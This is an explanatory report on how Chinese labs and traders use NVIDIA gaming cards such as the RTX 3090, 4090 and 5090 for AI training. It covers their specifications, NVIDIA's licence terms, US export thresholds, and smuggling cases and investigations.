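# Consumer graphics cards as AI training hardware in China: the RTX 3090, the RTX 4090 and informal compute clusters

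## What are consumer graphics cards, and why would anyone train AI on them?

A consumer graphics card is a plug-in circuit board for a gaming PC. Its main component is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Drawing a game's scenes and training an AI model involve much of the same arithmetic. Since the United States restricted exports of data-centre accelerators (the chips that NVIDIA and others build for AI servers), Chinese workshops, small laboratories and rental operators have built clusters from gaming cards instead, mainly NVIDIA's RTX 3090 and RTX 4090. In 2026, China's largest technology firms reportedly began ordering millions of a related workstation card, the RTX Pro 5500.

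Researchers outside China also train AI on gaming cards. In its architecture paper for the RTX 3090, NVIDIA pitched the card at "creators, data scientists, AI developers, and extreme gamers". *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in several countries. The RTX 3090 was the most popular desktop GPU among them, and 85% of the respondents had no budget for renting computers in the cloud. A laboratory may use gaming cards because it lacks money or because it lacks permitted chips, and it is not always possible to tell which. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, trained a two-billion-parameter language model at Tsinghua University on up to 96 RTX 5090s, and said they chose the card for its cost and easy availability. They put the computing cost of their best model at under $6,900.

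### What the chip does during training

A language model is mostly a long series of multiplications between large tables of numbers, or matrices. Training adjusts the numbers in those tables, which are the model's parameters. In each training step, the GPU first runs a batch of example text forward through the model to get a prediction. It then works backward through the model's layers to calculate each parameter's gradient, which is how much a small change in that parameter would alter the error. An update rule called the optimiser then adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. Luo and colleagues used about 6.3 million tokens (words or fragments of words) in each step, so training on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 220,000 steps.

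Recent NVIDIA chips have special units, called Tensor Cores, that multiply matrices and add up the results. Gaming cards have them too, because NVIDIA uses small AI models to sharpen game images and generate extra frames, so a gaming card can also serve as a modest AI chip.

"Training" covers every process that sets a model's parameters, and its stages need very different amounts of hardware. *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of gaming and data-centre GPUs led from Guangzhou, describes pre-training as the first and by far the longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Fine-tuning then adapts the model with a smaller, more specific set of examples, as Meta did to turn Llama 2 into the chatbot Llama 2-Chat. Inference is running the finished model to answer queries. The paper cites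 Google's PaLM, whose pre-training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations and used 6,144 of Google's own chips for 64 days. A single RTX 4090 running nonstop at its peak speed would need about 480 years to do the same work, and a single H100, a data-centre accelerator, about 80. Pre-training a large model therefore requires many chips working together, whichever type is used.

Memory is a second limit. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters takes up 14 GB, so a 24 GB gaming card can run it. Training the same model in the usual way takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, because memory must also hold the gradients and the optimiser's records. That comes to 112 GB before any intermediate results, which is more than one H100 holds. Khandelwal and colleagues found no workable way to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model on a single GPU of any type they tried, including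 the H100. Splitting the model across several cards gets around this limit, but the cards must then constantly exchange data. Fine-tuning can take much less memory. With a method called LoRA, the user freezes the original parameters and trains only some small added matrices, which is one reason gaming cards are so common for fine-tuning.

### Gaming cards beside data-centre accelerators

The A100 and H100 in the table are the 80 GB versions that NVIDIA makes for its own server boards.

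| | VRAM | Memory bandwidth | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Interconnect | Power | Launch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 936 GB/s | 71 | PCIe 4 (64 GB/s); NVLink between two cards | 350 W | $1,499 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 165 | PCIe 4 (64 GB/s) | 450 W | $1,599 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 210 | PCIe 5 (128 GB/s) | 575 W | $1,999 |
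| A100 | 80 GB | 2,039 GB/s | 312 | NVLink (600 GB/s) | 400 W | No shop price; about $19,000 in 2024 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 989 | NVLink (900 GB/s) | 700 W | No shop price; about $30,000 in 2024 |

VRAM is the memory on the card, and it limits how large a model the card can hold. Memory bandwidth is how much data the chip can move to and from that memory per second; if it is too low, the Tensor Cores sit idle. The speed column counts operations on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, and US export limits use a related measure. Interconnect is the link that carries data between chips, either PCIe, the standard slot in a PC, or NVLink, NVIDIA's faster connection. Power is the most electricity the card should draw, nearly all of which becomes heat. The launch price is NVIDIA's initial US price for its own version of the card, and prices in China have often been quite different.

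The technical figures come from NVIDIA's A100 data sheet (2021), its H100 product page, and its RTX Blackwell architecture paper, which compares the three gaming cards. The H100 figure needs correcting because NVIDIA lists a 16-bit speed of 1,979, which assumes sparsity, a trick that skips some of the zeros in a matrix. Ordinary training is dense and does not benefit. According to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page, the dense values are half as large, and Lockwood gives a dense figure of 989.4.

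The launch prices come from Guru3D's *GPU Architecture* for the RTX 3090, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Reveals Ada Lovelace GPU Secrets* for the RTX 4090 and The FPS Review for the RTX 5090. The A100 and H100 are usually sold inside complete servers, so the table gives the prices that Khandelwal and colleagues used in 2024. Their H100 price is consistent with Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*, which reports a slower version on sale in Japan for over $30,000.

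The RTX 4090's appeal is that it offers about three times as much arithmetic per dollar as the H100. The H100 is six times as fast and has a little over three times the memory and memory bandwidth, but it costs almost nineteen times as much. However, the H100's interconnect is fourteen times as fast, and slow links matter more as a cluster grows.

### How NVIDIA keeps the two markets apart

NVIDIA uses some of the same chip designs in gaming cards and in more expensive data-centre and workstation cards. The RTX 3090 has the same GA102 design as the A40, a data-centre card, and the RTX A6000, a workstation card. The RTX 4090 shares the AD102 with the L40, another data-centre card. The RTX 5090 shares the GB202 with the RTX PRO 6000, as Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* describes and NVIDIA confirms. The A100 and H100, however, have chip designs that no gaming card uses, and a faster, more expensive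 type of memory.

Memory is the most visible difference between professional and gaming cards built on the same chip. The A40, A6000 and L40 each have 48 GB, compared with 24 GB on their gaming equivalents, and the RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB, compared with 32 GB. The extra memory is expensive. Khandelwal and colleagues put 2024 prices at $1,300 for an RTX 3090 and $4,800 for an A6000. The A40's memory is also slower than the RTX 3090's, moving 696 GB per second, a quarter less, but it has error correction, which protects long calculations from flipped bits.

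NVIDIA also limits the arithmetic on some gaming cards. A Tensor Core multiplies 16-bit numbers and keeps a running total, which in training normally has 32 bits so that rounding errors do not accumulate. The RTX 3090 reaches 142 trillion operations per second with a 16-bit total but only 71 trillion with a 32-bit one. The A40 has only 2% more Tensor Cores, yet NVIDIA rates it at 150 trillion with a 32-bit total. This gap is hard to explain except as a decision to limit the gaming card. The RTX 4090 does not show the same gap. The L40 is only about 10% faster than it at 16 bits, roughly what the L40's extra cores would provide.

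The RTX 3090 has a connector for NVLink, which links GPUs together, but NVIDIA left the connector off the RTX 4090. On professional cards of the RTX 3090's generation, NVLink joins two GPUs at up to 112 GB per second, according to NVIDIA. The A100 allows up to 16 GPUs to be joined in one server, at 600 GB per second each.

The driver, the software through which the operating system controls the card, can further limit how fast cards exchange data. Zhang and colleagues had to switch off direct transfers between RTX 4090s to get their inference software to work, so data had to take a slower route through the host computer's main memory. They warned that this might put the card at a disadvantage in their tests. They attributed the problem to an acknowledged bug in the RTX 40 series, so it is poor evidence of a deliberate policy.

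### The licence clause on data centres

In late 2017, NVIDIA added a ban on data-centre use to the licence for its GeForce driver, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Forbids GeForce Driver Deployment in Data Centers* (2017) reported. The old licence text, which NVIDIA still keeps online, makes an exception for blockchain processing, so cryptocurrency miners could keep running warehouses of gaming cards.

The newer wording has no such exception. In clause 2.8 of the driver agreement dated 25 February 2025, NVIDIA states that software for its GeForce (gaming) and Titan cards "is not licensed for datacenter deployment", and permits its use only on cards that the user owns. NVIDIA had already shipped the same clause with its 535-series drivers. Clause 2.7 separately bars users from providing "commercial hosting services" with the software, a term that fairly describes renting out RTX 4090s by the hour.

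The clause looks like a weak barrier. NVIDIA does not define "datacenter" in either text. Lambda Labs' *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban* pointed this out when the ban was new, using the example of a small rack of servers in an office. The licence covers the software and not the card, so an owner who breaches it loses the right to run the driver but keeps the hardware. NVIDIA's main route for disputes is arbitration in Santa Clara County, California, which is an awkward way to pursue the owner of a server room in China. The clause is also a term in a private contract, so putting an RTX 3090 in a data centre may breach it without breaking any export rule.

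### Informal clusters and H100-equivalents

An informal compute cluster is a group of networked machines built from consumer or rebuilt cards, outside NVIDIA's data-centre sales channels and without its support. The term applies regardless of size or legality, so it covers both a university's rack of RTX 3090s and a rental business with thousands of cards.

Analysts often compare such clusters with ordinary data centres by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, one H100 equals about fourteen RTX 3090s, six RTX 4090s or just under five RTX 5090s. The 96 cards at Tsinghua come to about 20 H100-equivalents. If the RTX 4090 is counted at its faster rate, with the 16-bit running total, only three cards match an H100, which doubles the apparent size of any RTX 4090 cluster.

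Peak speed is also a rough guide to how long a training run takes. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps on various GPUs and extrapolated to whole runs. For a model with one billion parameters, they estimated 30 days on eight RTX 3090s and 4 days on eight H100s. That is a seven- or eightfold difference, much smaller than the fourteenfold difference in peak speed. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the estimates were 1,250 days and 32 days, a nearly fortyfold difference. The larger model strains the gaming cards' 24 GB of memory, and the methods that make it fit slow training by moving data between cards or to the host computer, or by repeating calculations. A fixed conversion rate can therefore underestimate a gaming cluster's speed on small models and greatly overestimate it on larger ones.

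## Which graphics cards do US export rules keep out of China?

US export rules rate chips by peak speed, much as H100-equivalents do. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are above the limit for gaming cards, and the RTX 3090 is far below it. NVIDIA also makes two slower cards for the Chinese market, the RTX 4090D and RTX 5090D, which are just under the limit. But in 2025 the US government set a separate limit on memory bandwidth through private letters to chipmakers, and the RTX 5090D appears to exceed it.

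The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces these rules, sets technical thresholds rather than banning cards by name. To ship a chip above a threshold to China, a company needs a licence unless an exception applies.

### The 2022 rule and its interconnect limit

The rule that BIS released on 7 October 2022 covered a chip only if it met thresholds for both connection speed and computing speed. According to SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars*, the chip's links had to carry at least 600 GB per second in total, and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, had to reach 4,800. The A100 narrowly met both conditions, with an NVLink connection of 600 GB per second and a score of 4,992 (312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 312 × 16).

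The export rules left out gaming cards because their data connections were slow. The RTX 4090 scores higher than the A100 on speed, but its PCIe connection carries only 64 GB per second.

NVIDIA used the same gap to keep selling data-centre accelerators. It made the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links, and SemiAnalysis put shipments to China in the hundreds of thousands. BIS concluded that chips outside the rule could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and in October 2023 it dropped the interconnect test. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), announced the removal. In the rule itself, BIS told one public commenter that it was keeping the test, but the amended list of controlled chips does not include it.

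### Total processing performance

The measure of speed is now total processing performance, or TPP. In the October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defined it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

"Mac" stands for multiply-accumulate, the multiply-and-add step that Tensor Cores carry out, and MacTOPS is how many trillions of these steps the chip can theoretically perform each second. The formula doubles that number because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication. If a chip handles several number formats, its TPP is the highest value among them.

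Datasheet speeds already include the factor of two, so a card's score is its advertised speed times the bit length. In BIS's example, a chip reaches the limit of 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* (2024) wrongly tells readers to double the card's highest speed first. That method would give the RTX 4090D a score of about 9,400, nearly twice the limit, although the article correctly reported that NVIDIA could sell the card in China.

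BIS also counts only dense speeds, so a reader must halve the sparse figures that NVIDIA usually advertises for gaming cards.

The RTX 4090 has a dense 8-bit speed of about 661 trillion operations per second. Multiplying the unrounded figure by 8 gives a TPP of 5,285, which is 10% over the limit. Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20* (2024) gives the same result and lists NVIDIA's changes for the RTX 4090D. NVIDIA switched off 14 of the chip's 128 processor blocks but kept the maximum clock speed, the 24 GB of memory and the memory bandwidth. This lowers the TPP to 114/128 of 5,285, or 4,707, about 2% under the limit.

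Tom's Hardware also reported that NVIDIA had not fully locked the RTX 4090D, so owners could raise its clock speed until it performed like an RTX 4090. Overclocking does not affect the card's TPP, because BIS bases TPP on the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its literature.

The RTX 3090 has two 16-bit speeds, depending on the size of the running total. The BIS formula does not account for that size, so the faster speed counts, which is 142 trillion operations per second. The card's TPP is therefore 142 × 16, or 2,272, less than half the limit.

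NVIDIA advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion sparse 4-bit operations per second. The dense speed is half that, 1,676 trillion, and multiplying it by 4 for the bit length gives a TPP of 6,704, about 40% over the limit. NVIDIA advertises the RTX 5090D at 2,375 trillion, and the same calculation gives a TPP of 4,750, 1% under the limit.

### Performance density

A speed limit alone would let a buyer replace one large chip with several smaller ones. In 2023, BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a stand-in for how advanced a chip is, since newer designs and factories fit more computing power into the same area. CSET thinks officials wanted to lower the TPP limit to 1,600, but that change alone would also have restricted gaming cards and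 discontinued data-centre chips.

The die area includes every logic die made with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, which chipmakers generally use at 16 nanometres and below. According to CSET, a BIS official said in November 2023 that on-chip cache counts towards the area but separate stacks of memory do not. BIS also adds together all the chips on one circuit board, so splitting a fast processor into several slower ones on the same card would not avoid the controls.

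NVIDIA gives chip areas of 628.4 square millimetres for the RTX 3090, 608.5 for the RTX 4090 and 750 for the RTX 5090. The RTX 3090's density is therefore 2,272 ÷ 628.4, or 3.6, and the RTX 4090's is 8.7. The RTX 4090D uses the same chip as the RTX 4090 with parts of it turned off, so its area stays the same and its density falls to 7.7. The RTX 5090's density is 8.9 and the RTX 5090D's is 6.3.

The rule combines the two measures as follows. A "notice" means the exporter can use License Exception NAC, a shorter procedure than applying for a licence.

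| TPP | Performance density | For data centres | Not for data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence | Notice |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence | Neither |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice | Neither |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice | Neither |
| Other combinations | | Neither | Neither |

### The exemption for chips not meant for data centres

The right-hand column comes from Note 2 to entry 3A090, the part of the US control list that covers AI chips. The note exempts from the entry any chip that is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and has a TPP below 4,800. Performance density doesn't matter for these chips, so NVIDIA can sell the RTX 4090D in China despite its high performance density.

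The RTX 4090D, which has a density of 7.7, and the RTX 5090D would both need a full licence if NVIDIA marketed them for data centres. The RTX 3090, marketed the same way, would probably need only a notice, because its density is between 3.2 and 5.92. The A40, NVIDIA's data-centre card with the same chip design as the RTX 3090, has a TPP of about 2,400 and a density of 3.8, so it falls into the notice class. A data-centre card with a chip as large as the RTX 4090's would need a TPP below about 1,950, 63% less than the RTX 4090's, to fall outside the limits entirely.

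US export rules do not bar the RTX 3090 from China, at least as NVIDIA sells it. The card falls well outside the 2023 rule, and its slow links to other chips would have kept it outside the 2022 rule too. Descriptions of it as banned are wrong but understandable, since the rules do cover the A100 and the A40 from the same generation.

The exemption depends on how the manufacturer designs and sells the chip. CSET says officials and lawyers will look for features that only a data centre needs, such as a socket for very fast links, and will read the company's press releases and datasheets. NVIDIA's driver licence bans data-centre use, which presumably helps the company argue that GeForce cards are not data-centre products. The RTX 4090D's classification does not change if a Chinese operator puts a thousand of them in a server hall.

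Other rules can still restrict a card because of who is buying it. A US exporter may need a licence to send even an ordinary graphics card to a company on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted organisations, or to a project the exporter knows is building a supercomputer in China.

### License Exception NAC

Gaming cards with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, such as the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, qualify for an exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The exporter must have a written purchase order and must notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) at least 25 days before shipping. According to the bureau's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, the notice includes the card's TPP, its performance density, and a datasheet or similar document showing how the manufacturer designed and marketed it. BIS reviews the notice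 with other agencies. On the twenty-fifth day, BIS uses its online system either to issue a confirmation number, which allows the shipment, or to tell the exporter to apply for a licence. One notice can cover repeated shipments of the same product to the same user, up to the quantity and value it states.

The government can object to any shipment under this exception, so it is closer to an expedited licence, as CSET calls it. CSET noted in 2023 that the standard of review was unknown. The exception is also unavailable where a separate rule on end uses or end users requires a licence, except for a narrow set of sales outside the restricted countries.

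NVIDIA could have filed notices for the RTX 4090, but it redesigned the card instead, which suggests that it did not expect approval. In April 2024, PC Gamer reported that NVIDIA had been unable to sell the original card in China. The rules require clearance for the RTX 4090, but their effect on ordinary retail sales has been close to a ban.

### Confusion over the RTX 4090 and RTX 4090D

The RTX 4090's status was unclear for several weeks in late 2023. On 17 October, the day BIS announced the rule, NVIDIA (2023) listed the card in a securities filing among the products that would need a licence for China, along with the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40 and L40S. In a press release that day, BIS promised an exemption to "permit the export of chips for consumer applications", which readers could easily have thought covered the RTX 4090. Further down, BIS mentioned a notification requirement for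 "a small number of high-end gaming chips".

On 23 October the government told NVIDIA that some of the controls applied immediately. The order covered products with a TPP of 4,800 or more that were designed or marketed for data centres, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). NVIDIA named five affected products, but not the RTX 4090. Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs* said it was unclear whether the order covered the card.

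The rule took effect for the RTX 4090 on 17 November, as originally planned, because the US government had moved the date forward only for data-centre products. From then on, the card was subject to the notice requirement because its total processing performance (TPP) was 5,285. CSET used it as the standard example of a chip that an exporter can send to China only after notifying the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

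The technical corrections to the rule that BIS published in April 2024 did not ban the RTX 4090D. Tom's Hardware and PC Gamer first reported that a limit of 70 "weighted teraflops" had banned the card, which performs 73.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second, but both corrected their stories after hearing from NVIDIA. The limit applies to computer systems whose processors share memory, and it counts 64-bit arithmetic, which the RTX 4090D performs at only 1.15 trillion operations per second.

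In its corrections, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), BIS extended the notice requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they receive the card. This makes one example in CSET's earlier guide out of date, that of an exporter sending an RTX 4090 to a Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam without a licence. BIS also decided to judge licence applications for gaming cards case by case, whereas it normally denies those for the most powerful data-centre chips.

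### The 2025 limit on memory bandwidth

After the 2023 rule, NVIDIA designed a data-centre accelerator called the H20 for China. Its TPP is about 2,370, slightly more than an RTX 3090's, but its memory moves 4,000 GB per second, over four times as much. Fast memory is especially useful for inference, because the chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters as it generates an answer.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to ship the H20 to China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* (2025) reported that officials cited the chip's memory and interconnect bandwidth and its possible use in supercomputers. The requirement also covered other NVIDIA chips that matched the H20's bandwidth. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reported that AMD's MI308 came under a similar restriction,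 and that the government later told NVIDIA the requirement would last "for the indefinite future".

Intel told customers in China that three bandwidth thresholds would trigger a licence requirement, according to The Sun Daily's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* (2025), which cites the Financial Times. A chip would need a licence if its memory bandwidth reached 1,400 GB per second, its input and output bandwidth reached 1,100, or the two together reached 1,700. TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025) gives the same figures but also relies on the Financial Times, so it is not independent confirmation.

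BIS imposed these limits through "is informed" letters rather than a published regulation, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Chipmakers confirm new US export licensing approach consistent with US-China framework agreement*. These letters privately restrict exports by the manufacturer that receives them. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2025) adds that the limits cover shipments to China, Hong Kong, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, and to companies headquartered there.

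The RTX 3090, RTX 4090 and RTX 4090D have memory bandwidths of roughly 1,000 GB per second, well under Intel's thresholds. The RTX 5090 and RTX 5090D, at 1,792 GB per second, exceed both the memory and combined thresholds. However, the same thresholds may not apply to NVIDIA, whose public description of its letter refers to chips that match the H20. The RTX 5090D has less than half of the H20's memory bandwidth.

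There is good circumstantial evidence that Intel's memory bandwidth threshold also applies to NVIDIA. In August 2025, NVIDIA introduced the RTX 5090D V2 in China, with the same advertised AI speed as the RTX 5090D but 24 GB of memory instead of 32. Its memory bandwidth is 1,344 GB per second, 4% below Intel's threshold. NVIDIA would have had little reason to choose that bandwidth if its own limit were 4,000 GB per second.

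If NVIDIA's letter contains the lower threshold, the company cannot use License Exception NAC for the RTX 5090. BIS issued the letters under its rules on end uses, and the exception is unavailable when those rules require a licence. NVIDIA would have to apply for a licence, while an exporter without such a letter could still file a notice under the exception.

### The rules in December 2026

The 2023 thresholds, as corrected in 2024, appear to remain in force in December 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) last published a change to its treatment of chip shipments to China in January 2026, when it agreed to consider licences case by case for data-centre chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. This allows it to license the H200, whose TPP of about 15,800 is three times the RTX 4090's, but the change did not raise the threshold at which a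 gaming card needs clearance. In August 2026, BIS's online *License exceptions* still had instructions for filing a NAC notice. A November 2026 rule covers remote access to chips, which is discussed with the RTX Pro 5500.

The table shows how the limits apply to each card when an exporter ships it to an ordinary commercial buyer in China. The final column assumes that NVIDIA received the same bandwidth thresholds as Intel.

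| | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth | Published rules | NVIDIA's own exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 2,272 | 3.6 | 936 GB/s | No licence or notice | No licence or notice |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 1,008 GB/s | Notice | Notice |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 7.7 | 1,008 GB/s | No licence or notice | No licence or notice |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 8.9 | 1,792 GB/s | Notice | Licence |
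| RTX 5090D | 4,750 | 6.3 | 1,792 GB/s | No licence or notice | Licence |
| RTX 5090D V2 | 4,750 | 6.3 | 1,344 GB/s | No licence or notice | No licence or notice |

NVIDIA probably needs a licence to export the RTX 5090D to China, but a distributor elsewhere that already has some in stock and has received no letter from BIS apparently does not. Since April 2024, a companion exception called Advanced Computing Authorized has let a company in China pass an RTX 4090 to another Chinese company without notifying BIS, provided that no restriction on the buyer or the end use applies.

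## How do restricted cards still reach Chinese buyers?

An RTX 4090 in a Chinese server may have arrived legally. NVIDIA could ship the card to China without clearance until 17 November 2023, and owners there can generally keep or resell it. The RTX 3090 and RTX 4090D have never needed clearance. Other cards reached China in violation of US law because the exporter neither filed a notice nor obtained a licence.

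Knowing that a card is an RTX 4090 is not enough to tell which of these happened. The RTX 5090, however, went on sale in January 2025, when the limits were already in force, so it could never be freely exported to China. The RTX 5090s on open sale there are hard to explain without smuggling.

### Stock shipped before the deadline

The 2023 limits were announced a month before they applied to gaming cards, which gave suppliers time and an obvious reason to ship cards early. *NVIDIA Rushing RTX 4090 Shipments To China Before US Export Ban* (Law, 2023) reported that NVIDIA was hurrying its current batch of RTX 4090s to China before the deadline. The article relied on tech sites such as MyDrivers and Benchlife, and it wrongly said that NVIDIA had left the card out of its securities filing of 17 October. The rush is plausible, but the article gave no quantities, so the number of cards shipped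 is unknown.

Prices rose almost at once. In the week of the announcement, Bloomberg (2023) found RTX 4090s priced as high as 29,000 yuan on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. That is roughly $3,960 at the exchange rates Bloomberg used, or two and a half times the US list price of $1,599. Retailers had also begun taking the card off their shelves, although some Chinese outlets still sold desktop PCs containing it. NVIDIA could still ship RTX 4090s freely at that point, so buyers and sellers were reacting to an expected shortage.

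### Second-hand cards

Used gaming cards are another lawful source, especially of RTX 3090s. Cryptocurrency miners bought so many RTX 30 series cards that NVIDIA added a limiter to some models to slow mining. Law recalls that users bypassed the limiter within six months. Ethereum, the main currency mined on GPUs, stopped using miners in September 2022, which freed their cards for other work.

Reselling a used RTX 4090 within China usually requires no US paperwork, but anyone who ships one into China from another country needs the same clearance as for a new card.

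The second-hand trade also has many fakes. Tom's Hardware's *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die* describes a broken card whose main chip turned out to be a piece of plastic when Brother Zhang, a well-known Chinese shop owner, examined it in June 2026. Repairers risk buying broken cards because they can sometimes fix a real one and resell it at a profit. An RTX 4090 advertised online may therefore not be a working card, or an RTX 4090 at all.

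### Export-compliant cards and China's import ban

NVIDIA's slower versions for China were meant to be the simple legal option, but the US and Chinese governments have both since restricted them. The US acted first, with its 2025 letters on memory bandwidth. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D under a 'full sales ban' in China* reported that new US restrictions had halted shipments of the RTX 5090D and led to cancelled orders. This is consistent with other evidence that the bandwidth limit NVIDIA received was low enough to cover the card. NVIDIA then introduced the RTX 5090D V2.

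In May 2026 China reportedly blocked the RTX 5090D V2 as well. According to Trivium China's *Beijing reportedly bans imports of some gaming chips* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, the authorities added the card to a customs ban list on 15 May, while NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was in Beijing for President Trump's state visit. Peddie, in *Second best not good enough, says China*, adds that customs officials told logistics companies and card makers that the card would not get import approval, and that the ban covers only this model. Global Trade Alert's *Government reportedly restricts the import of Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 gaming chips* (2026), a trade database entry, lists the restriction as in force but also calls it "reportedly" imposed, so it may rest on the same press coverage.

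The reason for the ban is unclear. Digital Citizen's *China reportedly blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090 D v2* suggests that China may not want a product weakened to satisfy foreign rules, or that officials may worry about buyers modifying the card for AI. Asia Times quotes some Chinese commentators who expected the ban to hurt gamers as well as hobbyists who run open AI models at home.

The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, had already called some US graphics products a security risk in 2025 and asked whether they contained back doors for the US government, according to Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025). That was a warning to buyers, whereas the customs measure stops a particular card at the border.

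With the RTX 5090D V2 blocked, the RTX 5080 is probably the fastest new gaming card NVIDIA can sell in China. It has only 16 GB of memory, less than an RTX 3090, which makes it a poor substitute for many AI tasks, so the Chinese ban may lead some buyers to choose used cards or smuggled RTX 5090s.

### The open trade in restricted cards

The fullest public account of the smuggling trade comes from Gamers Nexus, an American outlet that mainly reviews computer hardware. Its editor-in-chief, Steve Burke, and his colleagues spent about three weeks in Hong Kong, Taiwan and mainland China, and released a film of about three and a half hours in August 2025. The team also bought a smuggled GPU, according to its Online Journalism Awards entry, *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET*.

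Burke told ChinaTalk, in *How GPUs Get Smuggled to China*, that he looked for at least one person at each stage of the supply chain. He started with a user, Vinci Chow of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, who would not reveal his suppliers but suggested how to find others. Burke then searched a trading site for the names of restricted models, found them widely listed, and wrote to the sellers. Most were confused by his request for an interview, but two middlemen agreed. He also interviewed the owner of a shop that repairs and modifies cards, including restricted ones.

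The team found a Chinese national who bought used RTX 4090s from private sellers in the United States and sent them to China at a profit. A viewer met the buyer on the channel's behalf. Burke thought the buyer was the only person in the film who was clearly breaking the law.

One of the middlemen, a sole trader called Vincent, did not know which cards the United States restricted and asked Burke whether the RTX 5090 was banned. When Burke said yes, Vincent was baffled, because anyone could buy one on the market. The film shows a room whose walls are stacked with such cards.

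Traders in China had little to fear from speaking openly on camera. US law forbids exporting the cards without a license, but when Burke visited, China had no law against importing or selling them. Gamers Nexus describes what Americans call a black market as "just a market" to the Chinese, and Vincent said that what he bought was none of the Chinese government's business.

When Burke asked whether NVIDIA knew about the trade, several interviewees used the same Chinese idiom, saying the company keeps one eye open and one eye closed. This is the traders' belief and does not show what NVIDIA knew.

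The investigation is strong evidence that restricted gaming cards are easy to find in China and that private resale in other countries supplies some of them. It is much weaker evidence of how many of these cards are in China. Gamers Nexus values the black market at billions of dollars a year, but that figure covers high-end AI chips in general, so it is not an estimate for gaming cards.

### Prosecutions that mention gaming cards

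American prosecutors have brought at least one smuggling case that clearly involves RTX 4090s. In August 2025 they charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran a company called ALX Solutions in El Monte, California, with exporting chips to China without the required licences. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* says the exports took place between October 2022 and July 2025 and were worth tens of millions of dollars. Investigators identified at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Those companies never paid ALX Solutions, which instead received money from firms in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024.

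The department did not name the chips in its announcement, but Freifeld named them in a Reuters report on the criminal complaint. ALX Solutions had bought over 200 H100s from the server maker Super Micro and declared that the users were in Singapore and Japan. Prosecutors also accused the pair of illegally shipping GeForce RTX 4090s made by PNY, which builds cards around NVIDIA's chips.

Neither account gives the number or value of the RTX 4090s. At about $30,000 each, 200 H100s would cost $6 million, well short of the alleged total. Gaming cards could make up a large part of the difference, but so could more H100s or other products. Exports of RTX 4090s before 17 November 2023 would have been lawful in most cases, so only part of the period is relevant to those cards.

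The charge carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. A judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond and set a hearing on whether to keep Yang in custody. The department last updated its announcement in November 2025 and reported no plea or verdict, so the accusations remain unproven.

A larger case from October 2026 may involve gaming cards, but the evidence is thin. Federal agents arrested Greg Lui, owner of EarthMade Computer in southern California, on charges of conspiracy, smuggling and money laundering. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) describes the goods as high-end servers containing GPUs. Connor (2026) reported in *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA* that the case names both gaming cards.

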